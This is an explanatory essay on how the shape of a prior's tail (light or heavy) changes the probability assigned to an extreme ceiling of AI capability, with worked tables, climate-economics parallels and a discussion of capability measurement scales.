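# Light-tailed and heavy-tailed priors over the ceiling of AI capability

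## What is the ceiling of AI capability, and what is a prior over it?

Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the probability assigned to an imagined level of intelligence should fall quickly as the level becomes more extreme. Others consider it extreme to claim that machine intelligence has a limit anywhere near the human level, and think that anyone who makes this claim should provide the evidence.

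The disagreement, which surfaced in an online exchange in 2015, is about the ceiling of AI capability. The ceiling is the highest level that AI systems could reach with physically available resources, whether or not anyone ever builds such a system. The headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. Nobody has measured the headroom, so people can only assign probabilities to its possible sizes, and the two camps assign them very differently. For now, we can treat capability as a single number on an agreed scale, although choosing the scale raises its own difficulties.

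### Priors and tails

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. The distribution they hold afterwards is the posterior. Both words are relative to the evidence. For example, a doctor's probability that a patient has a certain disease is posterior to the symptoms and prior to the blood test. People discussing a prior over the ceiling can easily talk past each other if they assume different evidence. One may mean the prior of somebody who knows only that humans exist, while the other means the prior of somebody who also knows that unguided evolution produced them.

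By Bayes's theorem, the posterior probability of each possible ceiling is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that were the true ceiling. Evidence that is equally likely under two ceilings therefore leaves their relative odds unchanged. For example, a program that beats the world champion at chess shows that AI can exceed humans at chess. But this result is about as probable if the general ceiling is ten times the best human as if it is ten thousand times, so it hardly changes the odds between those two ceilings. Much of the evidence about very high ceilings is of this kind, so the posterior over them tends to keep the shape of the prior.

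The tail is the most important part of the shape. The tail probability of a quantity X at a value x is the probability that X exceeds x, written P(X > x). In a light-tailed distribution, this probability falls at least as fast as an exponential function as x increases, so each fixed increase in x removes at least a roughly fixed proportion of the remaining probability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential function.

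Adult height has a light tail and personal wealth a heavy one. No adult is three times as tall as the average adult, but plenty of people own a thousand times the average fortune. The type of tail also affects how far beyond a given point one should expect a value to lie. A stranger known to be over two metres tall is probably only a few centimetres above that, but a stranger known to own over a hundred million dollars could plausibly own three hundred million, or a billion. Someone whose prior over the ceiling of AI capability resembles the distribution of heights will treat a ceiling far above the best humans as nearly impossible, while someone whose prior resembles the distribution of wealth will not, even if the two agree about where the middle of the distribution lies.

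### The ceiling, the feasible level and the level reached

There is little doubt that AI capability has some ceiling. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argued that no machine, however intelligent, can transcend the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists more specific limits. The speed of light limits how fast information travels, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can contain. The Bekenstein bound is nearly enough on its own to show that a ceiling exists. If a finite region can hold only finitely much information, it can hold only finitely many different programs,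 and at least one of them must score highest on any given measure.

None of this shows where the ceiling is. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular capability, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

Theory also gives a remote upper bound. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed universal measure of intelligence, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. An idealised agent named AIXI attains the maximum score by definition. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, updates on what it observes and plans accordingly. No computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues explain that real systems can only approximate AIXI from below, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains. The ceiling therefore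 lies below AIXI by an unknown distance, and proofs about AIXI are not evidence that anything close to it is physically attainable.

Arguments about "how far AI can go" often slide between the ceiling and two lower quantities.

The feasible level is the highest capability that people, or the AI systems they build, could attain with the hardware, energy, money and research effort realistically available to them. It can be far below the ceiling, because an algorithm might be physically possible yet so hard to find that no research programme ever finds it. Genewein and colleagues call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, and add that diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling up computation might determine the level that AI attains. That is mostly a claim about the feasible level. Estimates of such limits remain tentative. Davidson, Hadshar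 and MacAskill (2025) presented theirs, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, as a rough research note and said they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The level reached by a given date is lower still, or at best equal, and depends on the pace of progress and on people's choices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (the quantity of computation, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. Ten more years at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion. Because compute is an input, its growth affects how soon AI systems might approach a limit but doesn't show where that limit is. Genewein and colleagues also note that some experiments, such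 as those on living organisms or whole economies, can't run faster than the processes they study unless somebody can simulate those processes precisely enough. This too affects dates more than the ceiling.

Old forecasts show why the ceiling of AI capability should be kept distinct from the level reached by a given date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) recalled that the statistician I. J. Good had predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000, and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had in 1996 predicted a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, by 2021. Neither prediction came true. The misses are strong evidence against those forecasts but almost none against a high ceiling, which is compatible with any amount of delay.

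Writing C for the ceiling, F for the feasible level and L for the level reached by some date, L can never exceed F, and F can never exceed C. So for any level x,

P(L > x) ≤ P(F > x) ≤ P(C > x).

A person can consistently give a 90% probability to a high ceiling and a 1% probability to AI getting near it this century. Swapping the two probabilities would be incoherent, because AI can get near a high ceiling only if the ceiling is high.

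### An extreme outcome as a product of three probabilities

Most people care about the ceiling because of what might happen if AI systems came close to it: a cure for most diseases, say, or the loss of human control. Call the level at which such a consequence becomes possible the threshold, and let x stand for it. For the consequence to occur, the ceiling must lie above x, AI systems must actually get above x, and the consequence must then follow. The probability is a product:

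P(outcome) = P(C > x) × P(L > x, given C > x) × P(consequence, given L > x).

The prior over the ceiling supplies only the starting value of P(C > x). Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the ceiling is high enough, a 20% chance that AI systems pass the threshold if it is, and a 30% chance that the consequence follows if they do. The product is 3%. If a light-tailed prior instead puts the chance of a high enough ceiling at one in a thousand, the product drops to 0.006%, and even certainty about the other two steps would raise it only to 0.1%. Raising the chance of a high enough ceiling from 50% to certainty only doubles the product, to 6%. A light tail can therefore make an extreme outcome negligible by itself, whereas under a heavy tail the outcome's probability still depends mostly on the other two steps.

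Chalmers listed obstacles to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines, and these obstacles correspond fairly neatly to the factors in the product. One, that humans are already at or near an upper limit of possible intelligence, is a claim about the ceiling, and he saw little reason to believe it. Others concern whether anyone reaches the ceiling: people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, each gain in intelligence might yield a smaller gain in the next generation, a disaster or a shortage of resources might intervene, or people might decide not to proceed. Another, chiefly about consequences, is that a capacity such as programming ability might grow explosively without improving the capacities that matter to us, such as solving scientific problems or waging war.

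Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational: humans or their machines would be disinclined to continue, or would actively prevent further progress. If he is right, the largest uncertainty is in the middle term of the product, which a prior over the ceiling does not cover.

Genewein and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a very high ceiling means omnipotence. Even a system far more intelligent than humans could not produce some arrangements of matter with finite energy, or predict some events from measurements of finite precision. Someone who thinks it absurd that machines could reshape matter at will may therefore have a good objection to that particular consequence, but not to a high ceiling.

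People can also count the same doubt twice. If someone lowers the probability of a high ceiling because the hardware would cost too much, then lowers the probability of reaching that ceiling for the same reason, the combined probability will be too low. Cost should affect the estimate of the feasible level, while the prior over the ceiling should reflect only what physics and computation allow.

### How far above humans superintelligence lies

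Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The idea is usually traced to Good, who in the mid-1960s described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by Chalmers). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest (reproduced on Wikipedia). Both definitions exclude programs that are superhuman at only one thing, such as the Go program AlphaGo. Neither gives a number for how far the system must exceed humans, and later writers have specified this in very different ways.

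At the low end, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires only that a system surpass humans in virtually all domains, without specifying by how much. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is more exact, but the margin it requires can be very small. For each family of tasks, it divides the machine's average lead over a group of human experts by the standard error of that lead. A result of 2 or more, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence, could count as superhuman. The standard error shrinks as the number of test items grows, so a longer test requires a smaller lead. If the lead varies from item to item with a standard deviation of ten points, a test of 400 items requires an average lead of one point, and a test of 10,000 items requires 0.2 points. The scale also has other conditions, including sustained self-improvement.

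The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will pass various milestones, defines superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against a claim about systems that are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Most of the other definitions use the best humans as the baseline, so comparing them with his requires knowing, among other things, how large the gap is between average and best.

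Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence relative to organisations. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Even with only ten thousand experts, that is 100,000 person-years of skilled work in a single year. They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010, because humans get more capable as their tools improve and the baseline would keep rising without a fixed date. In the limit, humans could match any superintelligence by building one first. Headroom needs a dated baseline for the same reason.

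Chalmers sets the highest threshold for superintelligence, requiring it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Elsewhere in the same paper, he suggests a multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say".

The choice among these bars largely determines whether superintelligence is a tail event, meaning an outcome far from where a prior puts most of its probability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the ceiling exceeds ten times the level of the best human, and a 5% chance that it exceeds a thousand times. If superintelligence means a statistically detectable lead over experts, this person must think it more likely than not to be possible, and the shape of the tail hardly matters. If it means a hundred times the best human, the probability is between 5% and 50%, depending on how quickly the tail falls between those points. If it means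 ten thousand times, the probability depends almost entirely on the tail. So two people with the same prior can disagree about whether superintelligence is far-fetched, because one has in mind a machine slightly better than a good research team and the other has in mind Chalmers's standard, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

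## How much does the shape of the tail change the probability of an extreme ceiling?

Suppose several people agree that there is a 10% chance that the ceiling exceeds ten times the best human level. They can still disagree enormously about the chance that it exceeds a hundred times the best human level, because their priors can have different shapes. The example below uses four standard formulas to calculate how large the disagreement can be. It is only illustrative, because the 10% is an assumption, not an estimate, and there is no particular reason to think these formulas describe AI.

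Let X be the ceiling in multiples of the best human level, so that X is at least 1. (Whether multiples are the right scale is a separate problem.) Each prior peaks at X = 1, where humans are already at the ceiling, and has one parameter that sets how quickly the probability falls from there. Requiring P(X > 10) = 10% fixes that parameter. Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

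- Half-normal on X − 1, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve: P(X > x) = 2Q((x − 1)/σ), with σ ≈ 5.47.
- Exponential on X − 1: P(X > x) = 10^(−(x − 1)/9).
- Half-normal on log₁₀ X, a relative of the lognormal distribution: P(X > x) = 2Q(log₁₀ x / s), with s ≈ 0.608.
- Pareto: P(X > x) = x^(−α), with α = 1, so that P(X > x) = 1/x.

| Prior | Median | P(X > 3) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) | P(X > 100) | P(X > 1,000) |
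|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal on X − 1 | 4.7 | 71% | 10% | 0.05% | 4 × 10⁻⁷³ | 10⁻⁷²⁴¹ |
| Exponential on X − 1 | 3.7 | 60% | 10% | 0.8% | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| Half-normal on log₁₀ X | 2.6 | 43% | 10% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 2.0 | 33% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The Pareto and exponential priors assign the same probability to a ceiling above ten times the human level, but the Pareto prior assigns a billion times more probability to a ceiling above a hundred times the human level.

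These gaps follow from how quickly each tail falls. Under the first prior, a ceiling of 10 lies 1.64σ above 1, and a ceiling of 100 lies 18.1σ above it. A normal tail falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance in units of σ, so the probability beyond 18.1σ is almost zero. The third prior has the same bell-shaped tail on a logarithmic scale, where 100 is only twice as far from 1 as 10 is. A ceiling of 100 is therefore 3.29σ away, with σ measured on the log scale, and the probability falls only to 0.1%. Under the exponential prior, the tail probability falls by a factor of ten each time X increases by 9. This happens ten times between 10 and 100, which takes the probability from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹¹. Under the Pareto prior, it falls by a factor of ten each time X increases tenfold, which happens once between 10 and 100.

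A probability like 4 × 10⁻⁷³ follows correctly from its formula, but it makes no sense as a person's degree of belief, because nobody could be that sure of having picked the right formula. Doubt about which formula is right is one source of heavy tails.

The third prior, the lognormal, is awkward to classify because it falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes it heavy-tailed, but faster than any power of x. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) counts "subexponential" distributions, including the lognormal, as fat-tailed and puts power laws such as the Pareto in a further class. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) notes that there is no generally accepted definition of a fat tail, and cites a scheme in which even the normal distribution counts as medium-tailed. It is therefore safer to ask people for their probabilities than to rely on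 the label, since two people can both call their prior heavy-tailed while one gives a thousandfold ceiling a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it less than one in a million.

### Below the point of agreement

The order of the four priors reverses below ten times the human level. The half-normal prior gives a 71% chance that the ceiling exceeds three times the best human, while the Pareto prior gives 33%. All four curves start at 100% when X = 1 and reach 10% when X = 10, but the Pareto curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out, whereas the half-normal curve stays high for a while and then falls steeply.

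A light tail therefore need not make modest superintelligence improbable. If superintelligence means three times the level of the best human, it is more likely to be possible under the half-normal prior than under the Pareto. With the earlier illustrative chances of 20% for passing the threshold and 30% for the consequence, the consequence has a probability of about 4.3% under the half-normal prior and 2% under the Pareto. For a threshold of a hundred times the human level, the probability is 0.06% under the Pareto and effectively zero under the half-normal. Someone who worries mainly about machines a few times better than the best people therefore has no reason to find a light-tailed prior more reassuring.

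The same reversal appears in the closest published precedent for this example, which comes from climate economics. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman, 2010) compared three distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. One had a normal upper tail, one a lognormal and one a Pareto. Weitzman set all three to give a 50% chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 800 parts per million, the chance of at least 6°C of warming was 25% with the normal tail, 24% with the lognormal and 22% with the Pareto. The normal tail gives a slightly higher figure here because 6°C of warming at that concentration corresponds to a sensitivity between the two points where the distributions agree. For at least 12°C, the order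 reversed and the differences were proportionally much larger, with chances of 0.03% for the normal tail, 0.65% for the lognormal and 2.8% for the Pareto.

### What the priors have in common

Making the priors agree at ten times the human level was arbitrary, and people might find it more natural to agree on the median. If all four priors have a median of twice the best human level, the Pareto stays the same and the other three change a great deal.

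| Prior, with the median at 2 | P(X > 3) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal on X − 1 | 18% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ |
| Exponential on X − 1 | 25% | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Half-normal on log₁₀ X | 29% | 2.5% | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 33% | 10% | 1% |

The reversal has disappeared, because every level above 2 now lies beyond the point where the priors agree. At each of these levels, a lighter tail gives a lower probability. Changing only the belief used to set the exponential prior's parameter has lowered its probability of a ceiling above ten times the human level from 10% to 0.2%.

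So what people hold fixed can matter as much as the family they choose, particularly at modest levels. At more extreme levels, the family matters more. The exponential prior gives a hundredfold ceiling a probability of 10⁻¹¹ in one table and about 10⁻³⁰ in the other, while the Pareto prior gives it 1% in both.

If each prior is set to give a 1% chance of a ceiling above a hundred times the human level, the chance of a ceiling above ten times is 81% under the half-normal prior, 66% under the exponential, 20% under the lognormal type and 10% under the Pareto. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a ceiling above ten times and 1% to one above a hundred times therefore has neither of the light-tailed priors, whatever they call their view. With a light tail on this scale, they could give a 1% chance to a hundredfold ceiling only if they were also fairly confident of a tenfold one.

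People often choose a family of distributions without noticing. Squiggle, a programming language for estimating uncertain quantities, turns two numbers joined by the word "to" into a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between them. Somebody who types "2 to 200" for the ceiling gives values above 1,000 a probability of about 0.26%, although neither number concerns values that high. A normal distribution with the same 90% interval would give them a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰.

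Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same problem in a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, which is light-tailed, to each set of three. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through all three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 0.02%.

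However, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly moved. This fits the pattern in the two tables. He summarised the combined forecast by the years at which it reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, and the researchers had supplied answers across much of that range. Curves fitted to the same stated points can differ only a little between those points, but a great deal beyond them. Arguments about the ceiling of AI capability usually concern levels beyond any point at which people have a firm view.

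### Learning that the ceiling exceeds ten times the human level

Return to the first table, where all four priors give a 10% chance of a ceiling above ten times the best human, and suppose that somebody proves that the ceiling is indeed above that level. How likely is it now to exceed a hundred times? Every ceiling above 100 is also above 10, so the new probability is just one entry in the table divided by another:

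P(X > 100, given X > 10) = P(X > 100) / P(X > 10).

Under the Pareto prior, this probability is 1% divided by 10%, which is 10%. It is about 1% under the lognormal, 10⁻¹⁰ under the exponential, and about 4 × 10⁻⁷² under the half-normal. Four people who each held one of these priors would have agreed beforehand on the chance of the discovery, but would draw very different conclusions from it.

After updating on the proof, the median ceiling is 11.7 times the human level under the half-normal prior, 12.7 under the exponential, 15.5 under the lognormal type and 20 under the Pareto. Someone with either of the light-tailed priors would accept the surprising proof but expect the ceiling to lie just above the level it established.

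The exponential prior is memoryless. Once the ceiling X is known to exceed some value, the excess has the same distribution as the original X − 1. The median excess is therefore always 2.7 multiples of the human level, whether that value is 1, 10 or 100. The Pareto prior has the same property for ratios. Once the ceiling is known to exceed some value, it always has an even chance of being at least double that value and a one in ten chance of being at least ten times as high.

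The proof would not help anyone choose among the four priors, because all four gave it the same 10% chance. Proof only that the ceiling exceeds twice the human level would even favour the light-tailed exponential prior, which gave that result a 77% chance, over the Pareto, which gave it 50%. The probability of a hundredfold ceiling would still rise under both priors, doubling from 1% to 2% under the Pareto.

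Evidence can distinguish the two priors only if it concerns ceilings above the point where they agree. A proof that the ceiling exceeds twenty times the human level would favour the Pareto over the exponential by about six and a half to one, and a proof that it exceeds a hundred times would favour it by a billion to one. Evidence that the ceiling is lower is much weaker. A proof that it lies below a hundred times the human level would barely change the odds, because the exponential prior gives that result a probability of practically 100% and the Pareto gives it 99%.

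### Why evidence about ordinary values says little about the tail

Even a lot of evidence about the middle of a distribution may not reveal its tail. For example, two priors can both match the exponential prior below X = 10 and differ only in how they distribute the remaining 10% above it. One keeps the exponential tail, and the other uses the Pareto tail. They give the same probability to every possible finding about values below 10, so no number of such findings can favour one over the other. But the chance of a hundredfold ceiling is 10⁻¹¹ with the exponential tail and 1% with the Pareto tail.

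People infer the tail of a distribution from its middle by assuming that one formula describes both. This assumption can be reasonable if a known mechanism supports it, as when many small independent influences add up to produce a roughly normal distribution. Without a known mechanism, choosing a formula means guessing the shape of the tail.

Distributions can agree at more than one point and still give very different probabilities of an extreme value. The three climate-sensitivity distributions that Weitzman compared agreed at both 3°C and 4.5°C. They were still fairly close at 6°C, where the chance of a sensitivity at least that high ran from 1.9% with the normal tail to 6.4% with the Pareto. At 20°C it ran from 4 × 10⁻³² to 0.2%. Someone who knew only the exact probabilities up to 4.5°C would have had no basis for choosing between the two 20°C figures.

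*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains that the probability of extreme events is inherently hard to learn from a finite body of data, because such events are rare by definition and the data contain few or none of them. The choice between a fat and a thin tail also matters more for more extreme events, because the ratio of the fat tail's probability to the thin tail's grows without limit even as both approach zero. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) concludes that people asking about events far outside experience must rely on their priors more than they would like, and that important results can depend on "seemingly casual decisions about how to model tail probabilities".

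Heyde and Kou argued in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* that it is surprisingly difficult to tell exponential-type (light) tails from power-type (heavy) tails using popular methods. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) used simulated samples from Pareto distributions to measure how often eight tests correctly rejected an exponential distribution. When the Pareto tail was only slightly heavier than an exponential one, with a shape parameter of 0.05, the tests succeeded between 13% and 24% of the time, even with 500 observations. When the tail was much heavier, with a shape parameter of 0.5, they succeeded at least 88% of the time with only 100 observations.

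The difficulty depends on how heavy the tail is. *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010) also reported high power against Pareto distributions with tail indices of 1 and 2, and less power as the tail became lighter. The Pareto prior in the first table has a tail index of 1, so it is an easy case. A statistician with a hundred independent ceilings drawn from it could almost certainly rule out the exponential.

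But there is only one ceiling of AI capability, and nobody has observed it. A hundred results from AI systems all concern that same ceiling, so they don't count as a hundred draws from the prior. At best, each result shows that the ceiling is at least as high as the level some system has reached. The tests therefore show how quickly the question could be settled for a quantity that people can sample repeatedly, such as the size of insurance claims, but they can't settle it for the ceiling of AI capability.

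Nordhaus objected that this picture of learning from samples is too narrow. He noted that, until recently, scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity came mostly from physical principles and not at all from sampling historical data. Knowledge of physical principles can constrain a tail directly. Nordhaus used the record of temperature and carbon dioxide in Antarctic ice to argue for cutting the distribution off at about 12°C, which would eliminate the most extreme outcomes regardless of the distribution's shape below that point.

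The objection is sound, and it applies to the ceiling of AI capability too. An argument from physics or the theory of computation could in principle rule out extreme values that no amount of testing could. The effect on the probability would depend on where the limit fell. With a limit of a million times the human level, the Pareto prior would still give a 1% chance of a ceiling above a hundred times the human level. A limit of a thousand times would lower this chance only to 0.9%, and a limit of two hundred times would lower it to about 0.5%. Only a limit of a hundred times or less would reduce it to zero.

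Such a cut-off also complicates the labels. Under the definition in Weitzman's 2009 article, any distribution with a finite maximum has a thin tail. If physics sets a maximum, every correct prior over the ceiling is thin-tailed by this definition, including a Pareto prior that stops at a million times the human level. Yet for thresholds up to a thousand times the human level, that prior gives almost exactly the probabilities in the bottom row of the first table. The practical question is how quickly a prior's probability falls between the human level and the thresholds people care about.

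## Does the answer depend on the scale on which capability is measured?

The examples so far expressed the ceiling as a multiple of the best human level, as if capability had a standard unit, like the kilogram for mass. Researchers use many different scales for capability, and switching between them can turn a heavy tail into a light one without changing anyone's beliefs.

Take the Pareto prior with α = 1, under which P(X > x) = 1/x. Let Y = log₁₀ X, which is the ceiling in orders of magnitude above the best human. Then

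P(Y > y) = P(X > 10^y) = 10^(−y),

which is an exponential distribution. A ceiling above a hundred times the human level is also a ceiling more than two orders of magnitude above it, and it has a probability of 1% either way. Two people with this prior would accept exactly the same bets. Yet the one who counts in multiples has a heavy-tailed prior, and the one who counts in orders of magnitude has a light-tailed prior.

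Suppose, for example, that X is the odds at which the best possible AI system would beat the best human in a contest without draws. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, a 400-point difference corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. Each row below describes one possible ceiling in four ways, and the last column gives the Pareto prior's probability that the true ceiling is higher.

| Odds | Orders of magnitude | Elo lead | Chance of winning | P(ceiling is higher) |
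|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1 | 400 | 90.9% | 10% |
| 100 to 1 | 2 | 800 | 99.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

This prior has a heavy tail in odds and a light tail in Elo points. If capability is measured as a chance of winning, the prior cannot extend past 100%. The last column stays the same because converting a level from one scale to another doesn't change the probability of passing it.

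The demand that probability should fall quickly as the level becomes more extreme rules out little until a scale is specified. The Pareto prior meets it when capability is measured in orders of magnitude, but not when it is measured in multiples of the human level. A prior with a heavy tail even in orders of magnitude is a much bolder view. One example is P(Y > y) = (1 + y)^(−3.32), where Y is the ceiling in orders of magnitude above the human level. Both this prior and the Pareto prior give a 10% chance of a ceiling above ten times the human level, but this one gives a 0.1% chance of a ceiling above ten million times, while the Pareto prior gives one chance in ten million.

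### What each scale permits

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from a relation such as "is at least as capable as" to numbers. On some scales only the order of the numbers has meaning, while interval scales also give meaning to differences and ratio scales to ratios. If only the order has meaning, the numbers can be replaced by any others in the same order, and a suitable replacement can turn any continuous distribution into any other. Whether a prior on such a scale is light-tailed or heavy-tailed therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

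IQ has a light tail by convention. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that test publishers simply normalise modern scores to a normal distribution with a mean of 100. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean one and a half times the intelligence of a score of 100. With the usual standard deviation of 15, the top-ranked person among eight billion would score about 195. Higher scores can't be defined by rank in the population, so the scale stops being usable at about the point where headroom above humans begins.

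Elo differences are meaningful because they predict results. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the ratios between ratings but none of the predictions, so the ratios are not meaningful.

Percentage benchmarks stop at 100%, so any prior over the highest possible score has a light tail. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on this scale, but it removes nine out of ten errors. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should state what a higher score means, because different theories of capability define quantities that are not directly comparable. Two such quantities are average accuracy and the ability estimated by item response theory, a statistical method that infers the ability of systems and the difficulty of questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index allows only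 relative comparisons between models.

The Legg–Hutter score also has a maximum. Its formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that needs 100 bits gets a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments are more complex than that, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. Two agents could differ enormously in their ability to do science and have scores that differ only after many decimal places. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a natural version of the measure in which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Since no score can exceed 1, even the ideal agent AIXI is then at most twice as "intelligent"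 as a random one.

The ranking can also change with the reference machine, the universal computer used to calculate program lengths. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Time horizons behave in the opposite way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Hours have a true zero, so ratios of horizons are well defined. But METR (2026) sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can, would have an infinite horizon. *Measuring AI Ability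 to Complete Long Software Tasks*, also by METR, adds that an infinite horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". If so, anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence is possible must assign some probability to an infinite horizon, which gives a heavier tail than any Pareto distribution, even if they believe only that machines could match people.

Long horizons are also hard to estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the test suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and that fitting reasonable alternative curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A variant of the measure, based on where a model's results cross those of humans, is far more sensitive to assumptions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used this variant to calculate a horizon of more than 800,000 years for one model. The estimate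 fell to 35.9 minutes when the calculation assumed that properly motivated humans would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The author warned readers not to over-interpret the larger number.

Effective compute also has natural units, and forecasters usually count it in orders of magnitude, such as a range of 6 to 16 for how much AI software can still improve. But effective compute is an input, so the tail of the output depends on how output grows with compute. If output grows as the fourth root of effective compute, ten times the output needs ten thousand times the compute. A Pareto prior with α = 1 over compute then becomes a Pareto prior with α = 4 over output, and the chance of a hundredfold gain is 1% for compute but 10⁻⁸ for output. If output grows only with the logarithm of compute, the same prior gives output an exponential tail.

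In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a scale on which ratios would be meaningful. He asks AI models to continue sequences and measures each item's difficulty in bits. The difficulty reflects how many bits of hint a reference language model needs to reach the right continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it then takes. As the bits rise steadily, the computation needed to search for the answer grows exponentially. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model he tested, the fitted success rate fell to a third at about 190 bits. The hardest item, at 380 bits, was twice as difficult in bits but about 10⁵⁷ times as difficult in search effort. With a second reference model of the same size, the one-third point was 178 bits, so the unit still depends somewhat on the choice of reference model.

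### Is human ability normal or lognormal?

People sometimes argue for a light tail on the grounds that human intelligence follows a bell curve, though this is disputed. On one view, many small genetic and environmental influences add up, which would make ability roughly normal. On the other, the influences multiply, because a brain that is poor enough in one respect works badly however good the rest is. Ability would then be closer to lognormal, since products of many factors tend towards that distribution.

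Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ normally distributed (i.e., is it really a ‘bell curve’)?*, tested 1,853 people without forcing their scores into a bell curve. The scores still looked normal and did not depart significantly from normality in a formal test (p = 0.53). But each score was a weighted average of results on many tasks, and averaging tends to produce a bell curve by itself. Erceg and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much of the shape comes from intelligence. Averaging had the same effect on Francis Galton's nineteenth-century data. According to *The Myth of the Bell Curve*, his measurements of traits such as strength and eyesight fitted a normal curve imperfectly, but the fit became very good once he averaged standardised scores. Erceg and colleagues' sample also contains little information about the tail, because a normal distribution would put only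 two or three of the 1,853 people more than three standard deviations above the mean.

The main difficulty is that even better tests couldn't show whether ability is normally or lognormally distributed. Suppose scores are normal, but true ability is ten raised to the power of the score. Ability is then lognormal, yet every person keeps the same rank and has given the same answers, so the test results fit both descriptions equally well. Choosing between them requires a reason from outside the scores to treat equal steps in the score as equal steps in ability.

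Measures with natural units avoid this problem, and the important ones are skewed. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who had published n papers fell roughly as 1/n². The share with at least n papers therefore falls roughly as 1/n, like the Pareto prior with α = 1. The economist Vilfredo Pareto used the distribution now named after him to describe high incomes in the 1890s.

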